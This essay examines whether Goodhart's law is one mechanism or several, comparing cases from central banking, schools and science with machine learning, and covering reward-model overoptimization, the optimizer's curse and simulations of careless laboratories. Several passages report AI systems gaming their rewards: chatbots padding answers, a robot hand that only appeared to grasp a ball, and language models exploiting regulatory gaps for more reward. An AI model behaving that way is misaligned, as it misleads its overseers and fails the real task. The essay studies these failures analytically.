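# Goodhart's law in institutions and machine learning: one mechanism or several?

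## What does Goodhart's law say, and what would make it one regularity?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people or systems are under pressure to improve it. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. Economists first applied it to monetary policy. Writers on education, policing, medicine and management then used it to explain, for example, why exam results can rise while pupils learn no more than before. Machine learning researchers now also use the name when a trained system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

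If central banks, schools and trained programs all go wrong through one mechanism, then half a century of records about institutions is evidence about how AI systems will behave. Those records are much weaker evidence if the failures merely look alike. It is hard to tell which is true, partly because the law has several wordings that make different claims.

### Three claims from the 1970s

The Bank of England asked Goodhart whether the British public's demand for money moved predictably with incomes and interest rates. He reported in 1970 that the relationship looked quite stable. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let it control the amount of money through interest rates alone. The new system began in 1971, and over the next two years broad money (cash plus bank deposits, including those that pay interest)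 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates implied. Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997) that his equation broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. He blames much of this on the change of rules. Banks that were newly free to compete offered such high interest on deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they borrowed.

What intrigued him was a pattern across countries. Equations of this sort misbehaved in most developed economies between 1972 and 1974, but the worst breakdown nearly always came in whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. At a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975 he turned this into a joke about "Goodhart's Law". The subject of the sentence was any "observed statistical regularity", which "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".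 His encyclopedia entry on the subject, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes the remark as a throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. (Whether events in Britain really ran that way is open to question.)

Goodhart's law is a claim about a correlation. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales in April predict weddings in June and, less well, births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might restrict the sale of rings. Couples would then marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation would vanish without anyone cheating or misreporting anything.

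Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, was worried about cheating and misreporting. He presented a version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's joke. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is a claim about how people behave, and one of his examples, which the article *Campbell's Law* retells, is the share of crimes that a police force solves. Officers judged on that figure can leave complaints unrecorded until they have solved them, or use plea bargains to press suspects into confessing to crimes they did not commit.

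In the same year the American economist Robert Lucas published a third claim, now known as the Lucas critique. Economists of the time described an economy by an equation of the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \epsilon_t),$$

where $y$ is the state of the economy, $x$ stands for policy and other outside forces, $\epsilon$ is random shock and $\theta$ is a set of numbers that the economist estimates from past data. To compare policies they fed different paths of $x$ into the equation and held $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ summarises the decisions of households and firms, as Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, and those decisions depend on what people expect, which depends on policy. Change the policy and $\theta$ moves.

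His simplest example is consumer spending. Suppose households spend a share $k$ of the income they expect to last, and ignore windfalls. An economist who sees only total income will find that each extra pound of income goes with extra spending of

$$k \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{lasting})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{lasting}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{passing})}.$$

With $k = 0.9$ and half of the variation in income temporary, the estimate is 0.45. If the government then replaces one-off rebates with permanent tax cuts, more of the variation is lasting and the estimate rises towards 0.9. An economist who relied on 0.45 would badly misjudge the new policy, even though the equation had forecast well under the old one. Lucas stressed that success at short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can evaluate a change of policy.

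Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and goes somewhat further, because it also covers how the authorities respond to a target. They want to report success, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by those they regulate. According to Steele, Lucas offered economists a remedy that Goodhart's sentence lacks, which is to build people's likely reactions into the model.

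Goodhart's entry credits Keith Hoskin with showing in 1996 that the idea applied well beyond money. The wording most people know dates from 1997, two decades after Goodhart's, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about examination performance, as Parker, Parsons and Azevedo note in *Goodhart’s Law*. Davies points out in *goodhart as epistemologist* that Goodhart was writing about officials who steer by a stand-in for something they cannot observe, a condition that was lost when "statistical regularity" became "measure". Temperature, by contrast, remains a good measure when a thermostat targets it, and a campaign against smallpox can target the number of infections. Davies is right that Goodhart's sentence doesn't cover the smallpox count, but the count can still be gamed. A district officer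 whose promotion depends on a low count can fail to record cases, as Campbell's police did. Davies treats that kind of gaming as a wider problem than Goodhart's.

### A school and a chatbot

Comparing cases from such different fields requires a common vocabulary. Suppose an education authority wants pupils to be good at mathematics. Their competence is the *goal*, which the authority cannot observe directly, so it sets an exam and pays schools a bonus for good results. The exam score is the *proxy*, the measure it rewards in place of the goal. A pupil whose competence merits 60 marks may score 68 because she had a lucky day, had drilled the usual question types, or had a teacher who quietly corrected her paper. The extra 8 marks are the *discrepancy*, so proxy = goal + discrepancy.

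*Optimization pressure* is how hard a process pushes the proxy up, so a bigger bonus adds pressure. A teacher who responds by correcting her students' answers is *gaming*, which means deliberately raising the proxy without serving the goal. Pressure can also work by *selection*, which means picking or copying whatever scores best, and this can happen without anyone trying to raise the proxy. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that a college that admits students on their school grades will tend to pick those who took easier classes, even if no student chooses classes differently because of the policy.

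The authority needs an *audit measure* to find out how much of a rise in scores is real. This is a second measure of the goal with no reward attached, such as a low-stakes test on the same syllabus. If exam scores rise by 15 points and low-stakes scores by 4, most of the gain is probably discrepancy. The audit measure also has errors, and it stays useful only while no reward depends on it.

Now suppose a company's goal is for its chatbot, a program built on a language model, to give helpful answers. The company shows people pairs of answers, asks which they prefer, and trains a second program, called a *reward model*, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a number, the *reward*, which serves as the proxy. The company can apply pressure in two ways. In *reinforcement learning*, it adjusts the language model over many rounds so that answers with a high reward become more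 probable. In *best-of-n*, it leaves the language model unchanged, generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Suppose the people who compared answers slightly favoured long ones. The reward model learns to score long answers higher, and the chatbot trained on it learns to pad its answers. This is *reward hacking*, in which a trained system scores well on its reward through behaviour its designers did not want. The trade publisher TDWI (2026) describes two older examples from simulations: a robot trained to move quickly that made itself very tall and fell over, and a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses and never finished the course.

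Researchers often measure the pressure on a language model by its effect, using the *KL divergence* between the optimized model and the starting one. For each answer the optimized model gives, they take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the optimized model and its probability under the starting model, and then average the results. The divergence, measured in nats, is zero if nothing has changed and ln 2, or about 0.7, if the optimized model gives each of its answers twice as often as the starting model did. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ when the same answer almost never comes up twice, so keeping the best of 16 answers moves the output by about 1.8 nats. The audit measure in such work may be a fresh panel of people or a "gold" reward model that the researchers hold back from training and treat as the truth.

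### A worse measure and a worse outcome

Strathern's sentence describes what happens to the measure but not to the thing measured. Popular use of the law conflates the two.

The school bonus could have different results in two towns where average competence and average exam score were both 60 beforehand and the exam average is now 75. In one town, the audit test averages 64. The exam now overstates the pupils' competence by 11 points, but they know more mathematics than before, and the authority may think the bonus worth its price. In the other, the audit test averages 55 because teachers dropped every topic that the exam seldom covers. Both towns fit Strathern's sentence, but pressure on the proxy damaged the goal only in the second. *Overoptimization* is the range in which further gains on the proxy come with losses on the goal. Campbell's sentence covers both outcomes, since he describes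 corruption of both the indicator and the social process. The distinction also matters in machine learning. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi note in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that researchers have built formal definitions to separate cases where optimizing a proxy helps the unknown goal from cases where it does harm.

Even "less informative" can mean more than one thing. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician who fits a prediction model to honest past data and publishes it, after which people who want a high prediction alter their own data at a cost. (This is Goodhart's own application of his law to machine learning, and it is not reward hacking, because people are gaming the program.) Suppose a characteristic has weight $\beta$ in the prediction and shifting it by an amount $a$ costs a person $\tfrac{c}{2}a^2$. The shift gains the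 person $\beta a$, so they choose $a = \beta/c$, which raises everyone's prediction by the same $\beta^2/c$. A statistician who knows $c$ can subtract this excess. The manipulation changes neither the ranking of people nor the goal, say borrowers' true ability to repay, though everyone bears its cost. If some people can alter their data at lower cost than others, the ranking becomes less accurate too, and subtracting the same amount from every prediction will not restore it.

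A report that Goodhart's law affected a school or a chatbot may mean that all the scores are too high, that the scores no longer distinguish good performance from bad, or that the goal itself is being met less well. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

### Four ways of being the same

In the weakest sense, the cases could be one regularity because they share a description, in which someone optimized a proxy and it diverged from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect at about this level, as optimization that collapses the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, and then find at least four mechanisms that can produce it. Given the shared description, an engineer who knows that schools drill pupils for the exam has reason to look for padding in a chatbot's answers. But the description gives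 no reason to expect a particular amount of padding, or to expect that more training will make it worse. For the same reason, TDWI overstates the case when it describes the falling robot and the circling boat as the law "operating exactly as predicted". Goodhart's sentence predicts that an observed correlation will break, and nobody had observed a correlation between falling over and walking.

A shared mathematical form is a stronger tie. Suppose that goal and discrepancy vary independently and follow bell curves, and that someone selects on their sum. A candidate who scores some distance above the average on the proxy should then, on average, lie above the average on the goal by that distance times

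$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{goal}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{discrepancy})}.$$

With equal variances, a candidate who wins by 10 points is really ahead by about 5, whether the candidates are job applicants or 16 draws from a language model. The result holds wherever the assumptions do. But somebody has to check the assumptions on the language model itself, and after that the job applicants add no further evidence about it. The same mathematical form can also arise from quite different causes. The fraction above, for example, appears in Lucas's account of consumer spending, where nobody is selecting anything.

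Evidence about institutions would probably help predict what happens in machine learning only if the two shared a causal process. A teacher offered a bonus for exam results learns what the exam contains, sees that drilling is easier than teaching, and shifts her effort to drilling. If training a chatbot involved corresponding steps, then whatever interrupts them in schools, such as less predictable questions, should also help in training, and an engineer could predict the direction of the effect, though not its size. Best-of-n sampling is hard to fit into this view, because the model that writes the answers never responds to the reward; a separate routine discards the lower-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning is closer to the teacher's case because it changes the model in response to reward, but using the same words for both does not settle the substantive question of whether adjusting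 numerical weights is the same process as a person's choice.

The most demanding sense requires a shared quantitative law, in which the same curve relates pressure to the loss on the goal in both institutions and machine learning, with constants that carry over or can be converted. Only such a law would let a researcher use the bonus at which hospitals start to do harm to calculate the point at which further training makes a chatbot worse. The researcher would first have to convert both kinds of pressure into a common unit, because institutions apply pressure through money, rankings and threats of closure, while pressure on language models is usually measured in nats.

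## What are the four kinds of Goodhart effect?

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms. He and Manheim worked them out more formally in 2018. MIRI's *New paper*, a short announcement of their work, illustrates all four with examples from basketball.

Height helps in basketball, but a team that recruits on height alone will get players who are less good than their height suggests, because ability also depends on other things (the *regressional* effect). Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play (the *extremal* effect). Someone who wants to be taller, and notices that good players are tall, will not grow taller by practising basketball (the *causal* effect). A player who hopes to turn professional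 can lie about his height (the *adversarial* effect).

### Choosing from what is there

Regressional and extremal effects need only selection. In the regressional kind, the proxy reflects both the goal and random noise, so picking the highest scores selects partly for noise. The basketball team does this, and so does best-of-n sampling when the reward model's scores contain random error. Only a proxy without error would prevent it, so Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect unavoidable. It is usually mild because the option with the highest score still has the highest expected value on the goal, though *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can fail when extreme errors are common enough.

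An extremal effect occurs when proxy and goal are related in one way over the ordinary range and in another way where the proxy is very high. Suppose an education authority has records from schools that set 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 hours of homework a week, and that average competence really depends on the hours $h$ like this:

$$G = 50 + 6h - \tfrac{1}{2}h^2.$$

The authority doesn't know the formula, so it fits a straight line to its records and gets $51 + 4h$, which is never off by more than one mark on those records. It then uses the line as its proxy, searches more widely for a school to copy, and finds one that sets 12 hours of homework. The line predicts a competence of 99, but the true figure is 50, the same as with no homework. Competence peaks at 6 hours, so copying a school that set slightly less than 12 hours would have done some good.

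Homework followed the same formula throughout this example, but the authority's straight line was too simple to fit it. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *model insufficiency*. Their other extremal sub-type is a *change in regime*, where the relation itself differs beyond some point. For example, if a gauge reads low in winds stronger than it was built for, its readings will predict damage well in ordinary weather and badly in a hurricane. The two sub-types call for different precautions. More precise records from the same schools would have revealed the curve in the homework data, but readings from calm days can't show how the gauge behaves in a hurricane, however many are taken.

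*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional and extremal kinds to interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp. Garrabrant illustrates the difference with a geometric example. The proxy and the goal are positively correlated, but only points inside a circle around the average are possible. If someone draws points at random and keeps the one with the highest proxy value, drawing more points improves the goal at first. But enough draws lead to the point on the circle where the proxy is highest, and there the goal is only average. If both followed bell curves and there were no circle, the goal would keep rising.

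The best-measured case in machine learning comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They optimized a language model's answers against one reward model and checked them with a gold one. The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. A regressional effect with well-behaved noise would slow the rise but could not turn it into a fall. Gao and colleagues therefore read the regressional effect off $\alpha$, as the amount by which the gold score's initial slope falls short of the proxy's, and attribute $\beta$ mostly to an extremal effect. The reward model had learned from ordinary answers, and optimization produced answers unlike them. This is an interpretation and they did not test it separately. As they acknowledge, badly behaved noise could also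 make the gold score fall.

An extremal effect stops if the selected options stay within the range where somebody has checked the relation between the proxy and the goal, or if somebody extends the check to cover options outside that range.

### Acting on the measure

A causal Goodhart effect arises when someone changes the system instead of choosing from it. Suppose parents' interest in education affects both the number of books at home and the child's competence, but the books themselves don't affect competence. Say each point of interest adds one book and one mark, and interest accounts for half the variation in books. If everything follows bell curves, a scholarship committee that picks children from homes with ten more books than average will get children who are, on average, 5 marks better. A government that relies on the same correlation to give every home ten more books will get no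 improvement.

The gift of books is an example of *metric manipulation*, the simplest of Manheim and Garrabrant's three causal sub-types, in which someone sets the proxy directly. In an *intermediary intervention*, someone sets a variable that lies between the goal and the proxy. For example, a pupil's competence determines her written answers, which determine her mark, so giving her the answers raises her mark without improving her competence. In a *shared cause intervention*, someone changes a common cause of the goal and the proxy. If a government somehow made every parent intensely interested in education, children's competence would improve, but the number of books in a home would then be a poor predictor of a child's competence.

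This can happen even when the optimizer has no false beliefs. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a planner with a correct model of wind speeds who builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. In a follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that an optimizer with a mistaken causal model suffers regressional or extremal effects, which caution can deal with. Causal effects proper, he says, arise when the optimizer's action changes the causal structure. They are harder to avoid because the action invalidates the model the optimizer used to predict the action's results. He alludes to China's killing of crop-eating birds, which also ate other pests.

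Gao and colleagues mention an example of an intermediary intervention in machine learning. A robotic hand, trained on human feedback to grasp a ball, learned only to appear to grasp it. A successful grasp had caused the right appearance, which had caused approval, but the hand produced the appearance without the grasp.

Researchers have more systematic evidence on what they call causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained programs to copy an expert's actions. They found, in several control tasks and in realistic driving, that giving a program more information could make it perform worse, because it picked up on things that accompanied the expert's actions but did not cause them. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands beside a bowl, which may learn to locate the bowl instead. The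 survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same confusion in three robot tasks with reward functions learned from people's comparisons, even when there were many comparisons. Under Manheim's distinction, however, most of these cases are mistaken models, not causal Goodhart effects. Majka and colleagues instead treat learning without knowledge of the causal structure as itself a source of Goodhart effects, and they separate three structures that produce them.

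To stop a causal Goodhart effect, the person or program has to act on something that causes the goal. Finding that cause generally takes experiments, which are also the remedy de Haan and colleagues propose.

### When somebody else has a goal

An adversarial effect occurs when an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's breaks the link between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant, who use "regulator" to mean whoever sets the measure, divide these effects into two families.

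In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent knows what the regulator will select on and arranges the options beforehand, though the regulator has offered it nothing. Suppose the regulator scores options by $M_R = G_R + X$, where $X$ is the discrepancy, and the agent, whose goal is $G_A$, first keeps only the options with a large $G_A \cdot X$. The remaining options either suit the agent and have a high discrepancy, or don't suit it and have a low one. When the regulator picks the highest scores, it tends to discard the options that don't suit the agent. A contractor who draws up the shortlist for a ministry could do this without falsifying any figures.

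The other family is the *cobra effect*, named after a story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a supposed event. Here the regulator's incentive gives the agent a reason to raise the measure. In the normal version, the agent finds a cause of the measure that the regulator overlooked, such as breeding. In the non-causal version, the agent only selects, which makes a regressional effect worse. For example, a school paid for exam results might enrol children who score well relative to their ability.

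The police who leave complaints unrecorded until they have solved them are a real institutional case. In machine learning, Gao and colleagues assumed in 2022 that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might no longer hold for models that could. That assumption was about GPT-3-generation models and should not be applied to current ones. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies language models that, after reinforcement learning in regulated settings, exploit gaps in the regulations without being instructed to, because doing so earns more reward.

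An adversarial effect would stop if the agent came to share the regulator's goal, or if the agent could neither learn what the measure is nor influence it.

### Trouble with the categories

Readers of Garrabrant's proposal objected that "adversarial" is too broad, and that it depends on who acts, whereas the regressional and extremal kinds are statistical patterns. Because the definitions are of such different types, nobody can show that the categories are mutually exclusive or exhaustive. Manheim accepted much of this criticism. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) divides failures among several agents into five modes, including accidental steering, failed coordination, feeding another agent false or filtered inputs, and hijacking its goals. He also replied that every such failure is fundamentally a single-agent failure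 caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

If so, "adversarial" classifies cases on a different basis from the other labels. A teacher who alters marks is manipulating the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant count this as causal if she set the measure herself and adversarial if someone else did, although the marks become useless in the same way in both cases.

Another complaint was that the regressional kind isn't Goodhart's law. Height is an imperfect guide to basketball ability before the team starts using it, and may be just as good a guide among very tall players, so no regularity has collapsed. This seems right historically, and Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas originally discussed. But there is a practical reason to keep the category. When a reader asked whether the extremal kind was just a special case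 of the regressional kind, Garrabrant replied that the regressional effect is always present, so anyone measuring one of the others has to allow for it.

Real cases are also hard to sort. One writer, using the scheme to study how other people's agreement can mislead, classified the influence of personal power as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, and finally adversarial again. Gao and colleagues use long answers to illustrate both the extremal and causal kinds. Padding is extremal if longer answers were better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths that nobody rated, and causal if informative answers merely happened to be longer. The chatbot's output could look identical in both cases, but the trainers would need ratings of unusually long answers in the first and of padded answers of ordinary length in the second. The causal label is doubtful for best-of-n,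 which chooses among answers the model already writes. The longer ones would still be more informative on average, so the effect of choosing them would be regressional. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can teach the model to add length without information.

Mateusz argues in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* that every Goodhart failure comes from a mistaken belief about the causal relations among an action, the goal and its measurement. The belief may be wrong about what causes what, as when researchers target the amyloid plaques in Alzheimer's disease and these turn out to be only a symptom. It may also be wrong about the shape of the relation, as in the homework example, or about the size and frequency of random errors. This account is tidier than four kinds with unclear boundaries, but all it shows the cases to have in common is that someone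 who knew all the relevant facts could have chosen better, which is true of most bad decisions.

### Which kinds have evidence on both sides?

Garrabrant wrote that Goodhart's law is "not a single phenomenon". If he is right, a school that games its exam results is not evidence about a reward model that fails on unfamiliar answers just because both are examples of Goodhart's law. A case from institutions could at most be evidence about a machine learning case of the same kind, or the reverse, and only if that kind has good examples in both fields.

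The regressional kind occurs in both institutions and machine learning, but it is mathematically guaranteed wherever a proxy contains random error, so evidence from one field adds nothing about whether it will happen in the other. For the extremal kind, Gao and colleagues have measured curves in machine learning, while Manheim and Garrabrant's example from public policy is an oversimplified relationship, with no specific policy named.

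The robotic hand is the machine-learning example of a causal effect, while the institutional examples are mostly thought experiments, such as the windmills and the restrictions on wedding rings. The British money figures of the early 1970s may be the best institutional candidate, because the Bank of England changed its rules and so altered the relationship it was relying on, though the banks were also pursuing their own profits.

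Adversarial effects, in which agents game a measure, are the best documented kind in institutions, but the machine-learning cases are recent. Hennessy and Goodhart's model, in which people game a program, is closer to the school case than to the chatbot case. The most careful measurements from machine learning come from an experiment whose designers expected no gaming.

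## Can a measure fail when nobody is gaming it?

Selecting on a proxy is enough to make it misleading, even if nobody tries to raise it. Suppose a company tests 1,000 job applicants and hires whoever scores highest. Each score is the applicant's ability (the goal) plus luck on the day (the discrepancy). Ability and luck are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

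The best of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of ability and luck add, so the winner's expected score is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Ability accounts for half the variance in scores and therefore for half of her lead, so her expected ability is about 2.3. If the company could have observed ability directly, it could have expected about 3.2. If she took the test again, with fresh luck, her expected score would be 2.3. Statisticians call this fall *regression to the mean*.

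| Applicants | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected ability | Expected ability of the ablest applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The gap between the winner's score and ability widens as the pool grows, but the winner's ability also keeps rising. The company never reaches overoptimization, though it could if extreme luck were common enough.

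Selection can also make a sound test look inaccurate. Across all applicants, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71. Among the top tenth by score it is only 0.38, because their scores vary little while their luck still varies a lot. A company that checked the test only on the people it had shortlisted might conclude that the test had become less accurate.

### The optimizer's curse

The same thing happens to anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one that looks best. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the estimate for the chosen option will on average be too high, even if the estimate for each option is right on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $V$ be an option's estimated value and $\mu$ its true value. Call the option with the highest estimate $i$ and the option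 that is truly best $j$. Then

$$V_i - \mu_i \;\ge\; V_i - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than $j$, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i$. The last quantity averages zero because $j$ does not depend on the estimates. So the overestimate for the chosen option averages zero or more.

If a manager picks the project with the highest estimate from ten equally good ones, and the estimates have a standard deviation of £100,000, the chosen project will on average be worth £154,000 less than its estimate. With three projects, the figure is £85,000. The disappointment shrinks if one option is clearly better than the rest, but more slowly than the 2006 paper claimed. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* after a consultant found an error in the simulation.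 For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22, although the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time.

Errors that all the estimates share do much less damage, because selection favours only the errors that differ between options. If a company overestimates the oil in a field, every plan for developing it looks too good, but their ranking may not change.

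Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst treats each estimate as noisy evidence and combines it with prior beliefs about such options. For the job applicants, the analyst multiplies each score by the share of the variance that comes from ability, which is one half. This lowers the winner's estimate from 4.6 to 2.3, and on average her ability no longer falls short of it.

The correction doesn't change how good she is at the job, and if every score is equally noisy, it doesn't change who gets hired either. This is why the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is in the naive forecast, not the decision. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one applicant scores 4 on a test whose error variance is 7, and another scores 2 on a test whose error variance is 1. The corrected estimates are 4 × 1/8 = 0.5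 and 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the company should hire the applicant with the lower score.

Ben-Haim asks where the analyst's prior beliefs should come from. Firms that run many similar experiments can estimate them from data. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study online platforms that use the same experiments both to choose a change and to measure its effect, which inflates the measured effect. In the 2026 version, they report that their correction reduced this bias more than existing methods did, in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. A government choosing a single large reform has no comparable data.

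### How careless laboratories take over

In the hiring example, the pool never changes. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, modelled what happens when selection repeats and the winners' habits spread. They simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat or adjust their methods to win more rewards. The proxy is credit for publications, and the goal is a reliable scientific literature.

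Each lab has a *power* $W$, the probability that it gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. It also has an *effort* $e$, between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes to avoid false positives. Care takes time, so the probability that a lab starts a study in a given round is

$$h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e.$$

If the hypothesis is false, the lab still gets a positive result with probability

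$$\alpha = \frac{W}{1 + (1-W)e}.$$

In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation of labs, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result from a new study and no negative ones. After each round, the program draws ten labs at random and deletes the oldest, then draws ten again and copies the one with the most accumulated credit. The copy inherits its parent's traits, but each trait that the researchers left free to vary has a 1% chance of shifting by a small random amount. They ran each simulation for a million rounds and repeated it 50 times.

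Every lab began with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The equations show why those habits could not last. For a lab that does only new studies, they give:

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | Share of papers that are false | True findings per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 36% | 5.0 |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 69% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 88% | 8.0 |

Less careful labs publish more, so the simulation copies them more often. When Smaldino and McElreath held statistical power fixed and let effort vary, effort fell and false discoveries multiplied. When they held effort fixed and let power vary, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 100%, so every study supported its hypothesis. They call the second result unrealistic because no real lab could get away with confirming every hypothesis.

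The last column of the table shows that careless labs also publish more true findings, because power stays at 0.8 however careless a lab becomes. But readers can't pick these out, since the share of published findings that are true drops from 64% to 12%. If the goal were simply to get more true findings into print, selection on publications would have served it.

### What replication did and did not fix

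Smaldino and McElreath then allowed labs to repeat published studies, on terms that should have punished carelessness. Journals accepted every replication, each replication earned half the credit of a new result, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it had gained. Labs initially devoted 1% of their studies to replication, and this rate could evolve. The 2016 paper reported that the rate rose to about 8% while effort collapsed as before.

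That figure was wrong. In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) report that an independent programmer rebuilt the model from its published description and got a different curve. The original program had always used the starting rate of 1%, whatever rate a lab had inherited. In the corrected model, replication rises to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 rounds and then declines.

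The payoffs explain the rise and the decline. A replication earns 0.5 regardless of its result, while a new study at an effort of 75 earns only 0.125 on average because seven out of eight go unpublished. The quickest way to gain credit is therefore to replicate carelessly, so effort falls. Ignoring penalties, new studies earn more credit than replications once more than half of them come out positive, which happens at an effort of about 3.6. The original conclusion that effort collapses still holds, but replications cause the initial fall rather than merely failing to prevent it.

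Forcing labs to devote a quarter or even half of their studies to replication slowed the decline without stopping it. To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath compared fixed groups of careful and careless labs. With enough replication, the average careful lab had a higher total than the average careless one. But a few careless labs escaped exposure by luck and had the highest totals, so copying the top lab still meant copying a careless one. Kohrt and colleagues point to similar results without this copying rule in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019), where labs reproduce in proportion to their credit and the results are qualitatively the same.

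The outcome does reverse if labs can spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) models such labs and finds that high effort evolves even without replication. So selection on publications harms science only under some conditions, and a modeller has to know whether real labs face them.

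The evidence from real labs is suggestive at best. Pressure to publish has grown. Evolutionary biologists newly hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, a study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period despite repeated appeals for larger samples. But researchers may have knowingly run small studies because they yield more papers. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mixture of selection and strategy and say that the data cannot separate them. The data also do not test the model directly, because power in the model describes a lab's whole procedure and can be high even when its samples are small.

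### Embryos, feathers and simulated creatures

Natural selection can produce something like gaming in organisms that have no concept of a test. A human embryo secretes the hormone hCG, which keeps the mother's ovary producing the progesterone that early pregnancy needs. *Selfish evolution of placental hormones* (Keegan and Patten, 2022) summarises an account by McCoy and Haig in which the amount of hCG an embryo can produce is a proxy for its quality. Selection favours mothers whose bodies end a pregnancy when the signal is weak, because this saves resources for embryos more likely to thrive. It also favours embryos that send a strong signal by any means, and then mothers whose bodies require a stronger one.

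Keegan and Patten offer another explanation, which could be true alongside this one. Suppose two neighbouring genes reduce the mother's supply of a hormone and increase the supply from the placenta. Embryos that don't inherit the pair can't make up the shortfall and are miscarried. The pair can spread even if it benefits neither mothers nor offspring, and in that case the hormone need not be a test of quality.

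Mate choice may be a simpler example. Female tanagers may have come to prefer red males because birds get their red pigment from food, so deep colour indicates good health. *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers* suggests that males evolved microscopic feather structures that make the same pigment look redder. A male can then look healthier without having eaten better.

Computer simulations leave less room for rival explanations, because researchers can inspect the scoring rule and the program that beat it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts from people who evolve programs by copying the best scorers with random changes. The tall robot that falls over comes from one of these accounts. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average speed over ten seconds. He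 fixed the problem by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

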